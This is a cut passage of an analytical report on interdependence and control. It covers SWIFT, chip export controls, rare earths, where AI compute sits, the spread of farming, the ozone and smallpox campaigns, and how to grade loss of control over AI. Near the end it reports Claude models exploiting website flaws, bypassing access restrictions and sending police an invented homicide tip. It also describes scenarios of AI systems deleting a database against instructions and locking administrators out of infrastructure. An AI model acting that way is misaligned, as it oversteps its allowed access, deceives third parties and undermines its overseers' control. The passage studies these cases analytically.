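Hubs are hard to bypass. Suppose six banks send all their payment messages through one service, so that it carries the messages of all 15 pairs of banks. If two banks set up a direct line, the service still carries the messages of the other 14 pairs. Network researchers call the number of routes between pairs that run through a point its betweenness.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage". A state that controls a hub in the network can have this advantage and still not get what it wants.

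#### Payment messages

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT), a Belgian cooperative, carries the messages banks send one another to make international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's data to find people funding terrorist groups. Lawfare recounts that American and European pressure led SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks in 2012. SWIFT cut off some of them again in 2018, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran. The European Union opposed that decision and had legal authority over SWIFT, but could not protect the company or its member banks from American penalties.

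The EU ordered SWIFT to exclude several large Russian banks in 2022. This made trade with Russia slower and more expensive but did not end the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had set up its own messaging system in 2014, and China had launched a system for payments in yuan in 2015. In 2025 the EU extended its ban on messages with many Russian banks to all transactions with them, and then barred European companies from using Russia's card and instant payment systems. China signed up six more foreign banks as direct participants in its yuan payment system in June 2025. Europeans have also begun to worry about their own dependence, because they make many card payments through the American companies Visa and Mastercard. The European Central Bank decided in October 2025 to continue preparing a digital euro, which it hopes to be ready to issue in 2029.

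#### Advanced chips

The supply of AI chips depends on companies in several countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the leading ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and the chips need fast memory that comes mainly from South Korea. The United States can restrict exports from most of this supply chain because its export rules also cover foreign products made with American software or equipment.

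The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, with a large effect on Chinese manufacturing. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI also calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors.

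Chips are still being smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Trade records contain some evidence of the smuggling. China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China.

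American chip controls let the government cut off access to chips (a "chokepoint", in Farrell and Newman's terms), but they are poor at showing it who uses them (a "panopticon"). SWIFT's records name the sender and receiver of a payment, but the American government may not know where a chip goes after it is sold or who rents it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

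The controls have held back Chinese AI models less than Chinese hardware. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Without the controls, the gap might be smaller or Chinese companies might already lead, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The controls have failed if the American goal was to keep China several years behind, though they may have helped the United States stay ahead.

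#### Rare earths

China hosts the hub for rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside electric cars, missiles and computer equipment. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. Some foreign carmakers had to stop production within weeks. Applicants also had to describe their products and customers, so the system let Chinese officials monitor foreign manufacturers as well as cut off their supply.

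In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. The rule closely resembled the American one on foreign products made with American technology, and singled out advanced chips for case-by-case review. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its own export blacklist. Each state controlled something the other could not quickly replace, and used it mainly to make the other back down.

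China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by investing in an Australian producer. Japan took over a decade to reduce China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. In January 2026, China again used its position against Japan by banning exports of goods with military uses to the Japanese armed forces.

The United States is now trying to build its own supply of rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In February 2026 Trump announced a stockpile of critical minerals worth about $12 billion. These measures will take years to work, because the hard part is refining the metals and making the magnets. China has spent longer and more money trying to make its own advanced chips, and it still depends on foreign ones.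 These cases suggest that a state can expect to keep its hold over a hub for years, though each time it uses that hold, it gives others a reason to find alternatives.

### Where AI computing capacity is

Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI, which used customs records and data on Chinese production. The American share is still rising, and was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weak.

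Estimates of China's computing power are uncertain. Two separate estimates at ChinaTalk came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be a sixth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports for the world. ChinaTalk is confident in its number only to within a factor of ten, because nobody knows how much computing power China smuggles in or rents abroad. 80,000 Hours puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's, whereas Epoch AI's shares imply about seven times. All of these estimates put the United States far ahead, but they differ too much to show whether the controls are working better from one year to the next.

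Frontier developers are at least as concentrated. Poleg shows, with data up to August 2026, that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. The leading American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain has some authority over its staff and offices but not over its American parent company.

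Only the United States and China can therefore decide directly whether anyone develops frontier AI. Either can let development continue, whatever the other does, but stopping it would take both, which makes them a minimal decisive coalition for a halt in voting theory. This is the reverse of the Security Council, where one permanent member can block a resolution. If only the American government banned the training of more powerful models, Chinese developers would reach the same level some months later, assuming they could manage without new American models to learn from.

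This could change, though probably not soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of computing power will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031. It projects that Europe will have about 5% and all other countries outside the United States about 11%.

### Options for other states

States without frontier developers can still affect what the two leading states do, in some cases because they control an input. Taiwan could stop the supply of most new AI chips, and the Netherlands could stop the sale and repair of the machines that make them. Existing chips would keep working, so the effect would build up over a few years. Taiwan is very unlikely to cut off the United States, which it relies on for protection against China.

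Formal authority over a company gives a government less power when another state has authority over a later stage of production. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving technology to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, where the company packaged most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control.

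Geography can provide leverage too. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it would probably not derail the expansion of computing power.

The EU's influence over AI developers depends on access to its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models sold there to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Many companies will comply rather than lose 450 million customers. But a company can instead delay a product in Europe, as Meta and Apple have done with some AI features, and the act gives the EU much less power over a model that a developer uses only internally in California.

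States can get chips through alliances, but the supplier sets the terms. In November 2025 the United States allowed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, subject to security conditions. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) urge democracies to build up AI infrastructure together while they can. A country gains less from hosting data centres than their number suggests, because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, customers elsewhere can use them through the cloud.

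Joint rules give small states a say but cannot bind a large state that refuses them. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint an international scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. The panel can publish reports that other governments may act on, which is the same kind of influence that METR has over Anthropic.

### Who decides within each state

All these figures treat a state as a single actor, as Allison's first model of the Cuban missile crisis does. An index that gives the United States 72% of new AI computing power does not show whether the president, Congress or a few companies decide how to use it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The government can regulate these companies, but their executives decide from day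 to day which models to train and which customers to serve.

American policy on selling chips to China changed repeatedly between April 2025 and January 2026, although the United States remained about as powerful by any index and the hub of the chip supply chain stayed in the same place. In April the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. It reversed the decision in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25% of the revenue. Many members of Congress objected. The Commerce Department issued rules for such sales in January 2026.

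China was also divided over its response. Chinese technology companies wanted Nvidia's chips, but officials who wanted the country to rely on domestic chips discouraged them from buying the H20. Nobody can predict from a count of chips or steel how such a disagreement will be resolved.

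## Historical evidence: changes that nobody chose

Even a complete account of who decides on nuclear strikes, tax rates and chip exports would leave out changes that nobody decided on. For example, nobody decided that humanity would give up hunting and gathering, or that most people would live in cities. Several writers go further and argue that no one controlled the largest changes in history. If they are right, knowing who controls every decision would not be enough to explain why the world is the way it is.

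### Competition and the spread of farming

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors, such as states or firms, takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The test is what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, since people who grow up in the new world may well approve of it. Competition set up on purpose, such as an election, does not make a future evolutionary, and neither does a bargain that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied.

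Assadi's main historical example is farming. It produces more food from the same land than foraging does, so farming societies grew larger. When they fought foragers over land, they tended to win, and the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected the change, given the choice.

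Suppose two neighbouring groups of 50 people would both rather keep foraging. If one takes up farming and grows to 1,000, the other will struggle to keep its land. Each group therefore has a reason to farm whether or not its neighbour does, even though both would be happier if neither farmed.

Recent archaeology supports the claim that nobody planned the start of farming. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over the past decade scholars have moved towards seeing early domestication as a slow, unconscious process in which plants evolved into crops without anyone intending it, although they have not reached a consensus. On this view, farming began even less by choice than Assadi suggests, but ignorance may have mattered as much as competition.

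Farming spread in different ways in different regions. In western Anatolia, in modern Turkey, local foragers adopted some of it by choice or imitation. *Out-of-Anatolia* (Koptekin, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2025) reports the genome of a person who lived there around 7700 BCE, in a settlement with plastered floors and sickle blades like those of early villages further east. The person's ancestry was local, which suggests that ideas had arrived without migrants, though this is only one genome. When farming villages spread through the area about 700 years later, newcomers from the east settled there and had children with the descendants of local foragers.

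Most of Europe fits Assadi's account better. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* describes how opinion shifted decisively towards migration once geneticists found that central Europe's first farmers differed greatly from its foragers. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) then estimated how many foragers learned to farm. In its simulation, people move, have children, die and compete for resources, and foragers can learn from farmers nearby. The simulation had to match the speed at which farming crossed Europe, about a kilometre a year, and the ancestry of 618 people who lived there in the Neolithic, the period of early farming. It matched both only if fewer than one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager to farming each year.

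Farmers therefore mostly replaced Europe's foragers instead of teaching them to farm. But the simulation doesn't include warfare. Its farmers prevail because the same land supports more farmers than foragers, so the result is not evidence for Assadi's suggestion that farmers won by fighting.

Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, found that a population with about 50% forager ancestry survived in the wetlands of what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. It lasted some 3,000 years longer than such populations did in most of Europe. Women from farming communities joined the local groups, which combined a little farming with hunting and fishing, probably because early European farming methods did not suit the marshes. Some groups in the Baltic region and Scandinavia went back to foraging.

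### Whether farming made people worse off

The claim that almost no one would have chosen farming is harder to support. Bones provide some evidence, because poor diet and disease in childhood can stunt growth. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses of populations on several continents. However, *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that people in some regions had become shorter before farming began. Body size stayed fairly stable in China and the Levant, where people domesticated their own crops, and later increased in central and northern Europe. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes worse health as the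 general pattern, but reports that foragers and farmers differed less in many regions.

Spengler and colleagues trace the idea that farming was a bad bargain partly to anthropologists of the 1960s who wanted to improve the reputation of foragers. That may explain why the idea became popular, but it doesn't change the skeletal evidence that early farmers were shorter. A more basic problem with the idea is that we can't infer much about what people wanted from their height. They might have accepted worse health in return for more surviving children or a store of grain for the winter.

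In the Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi acknowledged that no one from the period left memoirs about becoming a farmer, and called the story of the shift to farming a "plausible big picture account". Assadi put more weight on whether people could choose than on whether they would have liked the result. The claim that they could not choose is weaker, but the evidence for it is strong, since no one in 9000 BCE could have organised a worldwide decision about farming. The claim is also less worrying, because a change that nobody chose can still be good.

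### Three ways to restrain competition

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future.

- **World government.** A state with a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** States or other actors could agree to avoid such practices and keep to the agreement without a higher authority.
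- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence were much easier than attack, a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

No world government has ever existed. Assadi warns that creating one would risk a global tyranny, which might last a very long time because no outside rival would show its subjects a better way of life.

People can coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. States find this harder because they often cannot commit to keeping a deal. If two states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the weaker state has no guarantee that the stronger one won't use its gains to demand more.

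Assadi cites the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as an example of a defensive advantage, because farmers could not reach the foragers there until ships improved. The Rhine-Meuse wetlands may have given foragers a similar advantage in the middle of a farming continent. Any such advantage ended around 2500 BCE, when migrants arrived and the ancestry of the population changed by more than 80%.

If nothing except these three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, then

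P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions have failed. The calculation also assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to AI systems first. Someone who gives each condition an even chance gets a lower bound of 12.5%. To bring it below 1%, they would have to think each condition about 80% likely.

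Assadi says that wealth can also hold competition back. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. They have no world government, binding agreement or special defensive advantage to protect them, but they can afford the cost. Assadi expects this freedom to be temporary, because population growth could eventually use up the surplus and slower technological change would give competition more time to eliminate practices that make countries less competitive. That may be true over thousands of years, but such a long timescale makes the formula a poor guide to the next century.

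### Blind forces and deliberate steering

Competition is only one reason people fail to choose their future. *On the emergence of history's reins* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) describes history as a succession of forces, in which physics best explains the world 10 billion years ago, biological evolution the world 10 million years ago, and culture the world 10,000 years ago. Each force gave rise to the next blindly, without anticipating or aiming at it. Early cultural change was mostly blind too. People made cheese, for example, long before they knew bacteria existed.

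Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think humans plan well only on small and medium scales. In their view, larger plans face three barriers: people do not understand the long-run effects of their actions, mostly care about nearer results, and struggle to work together. Markets can therefore produce outcomes that few buyers wanted. Many people chose to eat meat, for example, and the result was factory farming, which many of them find repugnant.

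Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call the point at which major historical changes would become deliberate the "Choice Transition". An actor or coalition with enough power would have to understand new forces as they emerged, care about the long term and coordinate well enough to act. It could then let only the forces it approved of become important. Many groups with different aims could do this without a single ruler by agreeing to prevent dangers they all recognised. Once in place, this control might never end, because those in charge could prevent anything from displacing them.

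Their account fits farming better than Assadi's in one respect. Even a world government in 9000 BCE could not have foreseen that farming would lead to cities, armies and measles. Assadi accepts that choosing a future takes knowledge as well as coordination, but leaves the problem of knowledge aside.

The theory's weak point is its test for which force is dominant, which is how often each would appear in a good explanation of events. The result depends on what one wants explained. Manhattan has a grid of streets because commissioners drew one in 1811, but New York became a great city largely because of its harbour and trade. Deliberate choice would therefore get most of the credit in an account of the grid, but much less in an account of the city's size.

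Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think some actor will very likely complete a Choice Transition eventually. AI could help by improving foresight and coordination, or it could intensify competition until little room is left for deliberate steering. Other writers call a related danger gradual disempowerment.

### Lee's claim that people never had control

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee argues that people are not losing control of technology because they never had it. Lee compares software engineers to mutations in biological evolution. They produce variations, and only those that suit existing tools, users and culture spread. Lee cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea designs the fishing boats of Brittany, because badly made boats sink and nobody copies them. Lee suggests that teenagers may similarly have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

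This is a good argument against the idea that a designer determines what a technology becomes, but a weaker argument that nobody has control. Breton boatbuilders wanted boats that floated, and those that did not were lost at sea, so selection gave the builders what they wanted. People lose control in such a process when it selects for something they do not want. Someone who can change what survives, such as a regulator who can ban a product, may also have a great deal of control without designing anything.

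Lee asks who "we" are and calls it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. But a firm or a group of governments can achieve particular goals without controlling technology as a whole.

The end of the essay also undermines its conclusion. Lee says that people can "nudge the process" through incentives, penalties and education, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. If so, people have some influence over technology, and they can lose it. Suppose a law raises the chance of a good outcome from 30% to 40%. Dahl's M, the difference its supporters make by passing it, is 0.1. If technology changes so that the same law raises the chance only from 30% to 31%, they have lost nine-tenths of their influence, whether or not the original amount counted as control.

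Lee also predicts that "outlawing specific technology developments will not be effective." Governments have outlawed some technologies, and in at least one case they measured the results, so this prediction can be tested against history.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ozone blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

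When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened the rules in 1990 and 1992, requiring rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol originally covered. Scientists who assessed the ozone layer for the UN in 2022 expected it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

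Most studies of power lack an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, but one exists for the Montreal Protocol. A NASA-led study in 2009 estimated that without the treaty, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The figure assumes that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% every year, and some countries would surely have acted on their own before things got that bad. Still, the projected loss is so large that the treaty probably prevented most of it.

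States also noticed when someone broke the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. Control requires this loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The treaty also had an unwanted effect, because many of the replacement chemicals are strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

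### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed in 1958 that the World Health Organization (WHO) should eradicate it, but the campaign had little money until 1967, when the disease was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. Health workers first tried to vaccinate whole populations, and later concentrated on finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The intensified campaign had cost about $300 million.

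The smallpox eradication campaign meets most of the definition of control. Its backers set the goal in advance, and there is no reason to think that smallpox, which had infected people for many centuries, would have vanished by itself. They also dealt with serious disturbances, such as the disease's return to Bangladesh in 1972 with refugees going home after the war of independence. Health workers eliminated it there again within four years. Some people had far less say than others. In South Asia, vaccination teams sometimes broke into homes and vaccinated people by force.

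### Why these efforts succeeded

Assadi gives the campaign against CFCs as an example of strong coordination, and it does show states restraining competition. A country that stayed out could have kept selling cheap CFCs while others paid for substitutes. The Montreal Protocol made this less attractive by restricting trade with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could expect to profit from selling the replacements.

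Smallpox is a different kind of case because almost nobody had anything to gain by keeping the disease. Countries still had to cooperate, since travellers could bring the virus back. Its eradication is evidence that people can carry out a worldwide plan, but not that they can hold back competition.

Two less successful efforts help to separate coordination from the other ingredients.

| Effort | Advantage to a country of not taking part | Means available | Result |
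|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, from 1987 | Cheaper products, but restricted trade | Affordable substitutes | About 99% eliminated |
| Smallpox, from 1967 | Almost none | Stable vaccine, visible symptoms, no animal host | No natural cases after 1977 |
| Malaria, from 1955 | Almost none | Insecticides and drugs that gradually lost their effect | WHO gave up its plan for worldwide eradication in 1969 |
| Carbon dioxide, from 1992 | Cheaper energy | Substitutes that were expensive for decades | Fossil-fuel emissions over 50% higher than in 1990 |

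The WHO led the campaigns against both malaria and smallpox, with similar support from governments. Its malaria campaign failed mainly because mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides and many countries could not keep up the work. Assadi's conditions don't cover such failures, because they concern whether actors can agree, not whether they have the means to carry out the agreement. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas allow for them by requiring that the actor have enough power.

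Nearly every state also joined the UN climate convention of 1992, so wide membership alone does not count as "strong" coordination. Assadi never says how strong coordination has to be. If it counts as strong only when it works, then strong coordination prevents unwanted outcomes by definition. A more useful test would use features observable beforehand, such as penalties for staying out and the price of substitutes.

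Lee's prediction about bans fails for CFCs but might hold for software, because a ban is easier to sustain when people can get what they want in another way. Hairspray buyers did not care which gas was in the can, but people choose a social network partly because their friends are on it.

CFCs and smallpox were also narrow targets. In both cases governments removed one harmful thing and left the rest of the economy largely unchanged. Nobody has steered a change as broad as the spread of farming or industry in this way. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas themselves class mass vaccination as small- or medium-scale steering.

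### How much a few cases can prove

One clear success and one clear failure are enough to show that people can sometimes, but not always, change the world's course on purpose. Such examples don't show how often these attempts succeed, because writers choose them after they know the outcome.

Focusing on the largest changes also biases the evidence. The more people a change affects, the less likely it is that any one group could have chosen it. A list of the largest changes in history will therefore mostly contain changes that nobody chose, even if people control most of the smaller changes in their lives.

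Successful restraint can also leave no trace. If neighbouring groups of foragers once agreed not to farm and kept to it for a thousand years, archaeologists digging up their camps would probably find evidence of foraging but not of the agreement.

A fairer test would list attempts first and then count how many worked. Disease eradication campaigns allow this because their organisers announce the goal in advance. Since the early twentieth century, international campaigns have set out to eradicate at least seven human diseases: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, polio and Guinea worm. Only smallpox has been eradicated, although polio and Guinea worm are now very rare. Hardly anyone opposed these goals, so the success rate is probably lower where powerful actors stand to lose.

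## Whether control is a matter of degree

The campaign to eradicate polio has cut cases by more than 99% since 1988 but has not yet eradicated the disease. Health workers therefore have a great deal of control over polio if control is a matter of degree, but they do not yet have control if it is all-or-nothing and requires meeting their goal of eradication. The same ambiguity causes more trouble in writing about AI, where "loss of control" can mean anything from a program ignoring an instruction to human extinction.

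### Control relative to actors and goals

Chin and colleagues hold that control depends on whose control is meant and which level of their goals is considered. Lower goals serve higher ones. A delivery company wants a certain truck to reach a certain town so that parcels arrive on time, and it wants parcels to arrive on time so that it makes a profit. If the driver skids off the road, the company can send another truck and keep control of its deliveries, but it can't if an earthquake stops most of its trucks. A driver who steals the parcels still controls the truck, but the company loses control of the delivery.

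People lost different amounts of control when the Titanic sank. The ship could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. The captain lost the ship and his life. Some surviving passengers arrived late and without their luggage, but they still achieved their more important goals of staying alive and reaching America. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the company could probably have brought its passengers safely to New York even after losing the ship.

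Many actors can also lose control together. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three developers supplied 88% of the language models that businesses used through programming interfaces in 2025. A fault in one developer's models could therefore disrupt many firms at once.

This graded view is built on a yes-or-no test. Chin and colleagues write control as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for reaching it. The answer is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. Control becomes a matter of degree only when someone adds up the answers for many goals. If one government passes the test for eight of its ten goals and another for three of ten, the first seems to have more control. But if only the second can feed and defend its people, the count is misleading. Any total therefore needs weights for the different goals, which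 Chin and colleagues do not supply.

How "reliably" an actor achieves its goals is also a matter of degree. A company that delivers 95% of its parcels on time is in control if the standard is 90%, but not if it is 99%. Chin and colleagues leave the standard to the context and to whoever sets the goal. That flexibility suits a general definition, but it allows an actor to still count as in control by lowering its own standard.

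The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that control has several dimensions. In Chin and colleagues' summary, control can be direct or indirect, and robust or not. For example, a driver controls a truck directly, while the company controls it indirectly by setting routes and bonuses. Robust control presumably means control that survives changing circumstances. If one actor's control is more direct and another's is more robust, we have to decide how much each dimension matters before we can say who has more control. Dahl had the same difficulty when he compared his power over students with the power of the police over parked cars. Control can therefore vary by degree even if no single scale can rank every case.

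Nyholm also questions whether more control is always better. Self-control is usually good, but complete control over another person is slavery. Less control over something is a loss only if someone had good reason to want that control.

### A scale of severity and persistence

The most detailed attempt to grade loss of control over AI is *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which assesses some of OpenAI's models. The paper reviews 130 works and identifies 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The paper grades these by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harm it has set off).

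| Grade | Criteria | Economic boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | An AI coding system deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that is difficult but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure |
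| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, with no recovery | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

The example of bounded loss is CyberChain Reaction, a scenario Kalra and Boudreaux published in 2025. Hospitals and ports nearly stop working after the AI system shuts out the people who run them. Staff take the systems offline and slowly recover, although the AI resists removal. Because recovery is possible, Stix and colleagues class the loss as bounded, along with seven others. The remaining four scenarios end in human extinction, which they class as strict loss because no later action could undo it.

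The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a 2011 American government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The boundary makes sense for American security officials, but it has little to do with control. A $1 billion loss would be more than ten times Tuvalu's annual output but would still count as a deviation.

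Stix and colleagues also argue that "loss of control" should not cover deviations, because none of the 12 scenarios fell below the boundary. This is weak evidence about what the term means, since people who write scenarios about dangerous AI have little reason to describe small mishaps.

The way they measured the two dimensions causes a bigger problem. They converted the estimated damage into a score:

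score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion).

Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, although the damage at the top of the scale is about 400,000 times as large. Stix and colleagues used the same score for severity and persistence because they could not estimate persistence separately, so every scenario lies on a straight line between the graph's two axes. A short, violent event and a long, mild one would appear at the same point if they cost the same. The written criteria distinguish bounded loss, where recovery is slow, from strict loss, where there is no recovery, but the graph shows this difference only as a larger sum of money. Stix and colleagues accept that money is an imperfect measure and invite others to find a better one.

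### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The models had exploited software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and got around restrictions on access to public data. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, in most cases a model worked around a restriction when it could not otherwise finish a task. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. The department says the tip was marked as spam and never reached its crime centre.

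These incidents were deviations on the scale of Stix and colleagues. Anthropic called their real-world impact minimal, and nothing suggests damage near $1.4 billion. They also seem to have been easy to stop. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases.

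Persistence is harder to judge than this suggests, because Stix and colleagues define it by how hard it is to interrupt the harm and do not make clear whether the time before anyone notices should count. The model submitted the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The time before discovery clearly matters under Chin and colleagues' definition, because an actor that fails to detect a problem cannot act on it, even if the remedy is simple.

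The severity of the incidents also depended partly on other people's safeguards. If the tip had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or led them to suspect an innocent person, even though the model would have done the same thing. Grading incidents by their outcomes therefore means crediting the developer for the police department's safeguards.

It is also unclear whether to grade the incidents one at a time or as part of a series. Anthropic had disclosed cybersecurity incidents in July and September that it considered much more severe. It found that in those incidents Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Even together, the known incidents probably caused far less than $1.4 billion in damage. But Stix and colleagues also warn that some deviations may be early signs of a larger loss of control, so a low grade for the harm so far offers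 little reassurance about the future.

Asking who lost control, as Chin and colleagues do, gives a more useful description. Anthropic lost control of where its tests took effect and seems to have regained it, while the police kept control of their investigation throughout.

### Definitions that require no way back

Whether the October incidents count as loss of control at all depends on the official definition. Stix and colleagues compare several, including these three.

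| Source | Definition | October incidents |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (2025) | Includes an AI system acting against its instructions or beyond its intended scope | Probably covered |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Covered on a literal reading |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | Not covered |

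Stix and colleagues would read the EU definition more narrowly. The code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk". A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and the October incidents had no such impact. Chin and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which also describes AI systems operating outside human control.

The 2025 report's definition comes closest to treating loss of control as a threshold, because it depends on whether people have a clear path to regaining control. But a path can exist without being clear. In CyberChain Reaction, the administrators have no clear path at first and still recover. People can also believe they could regain control when they no longer can. The definition describes what people know at the time, whereas a loss is irreversible only if nothing anyone does later can undo it.

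Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what people would lose if AI systems seized power, and distinguishes three possibilities:

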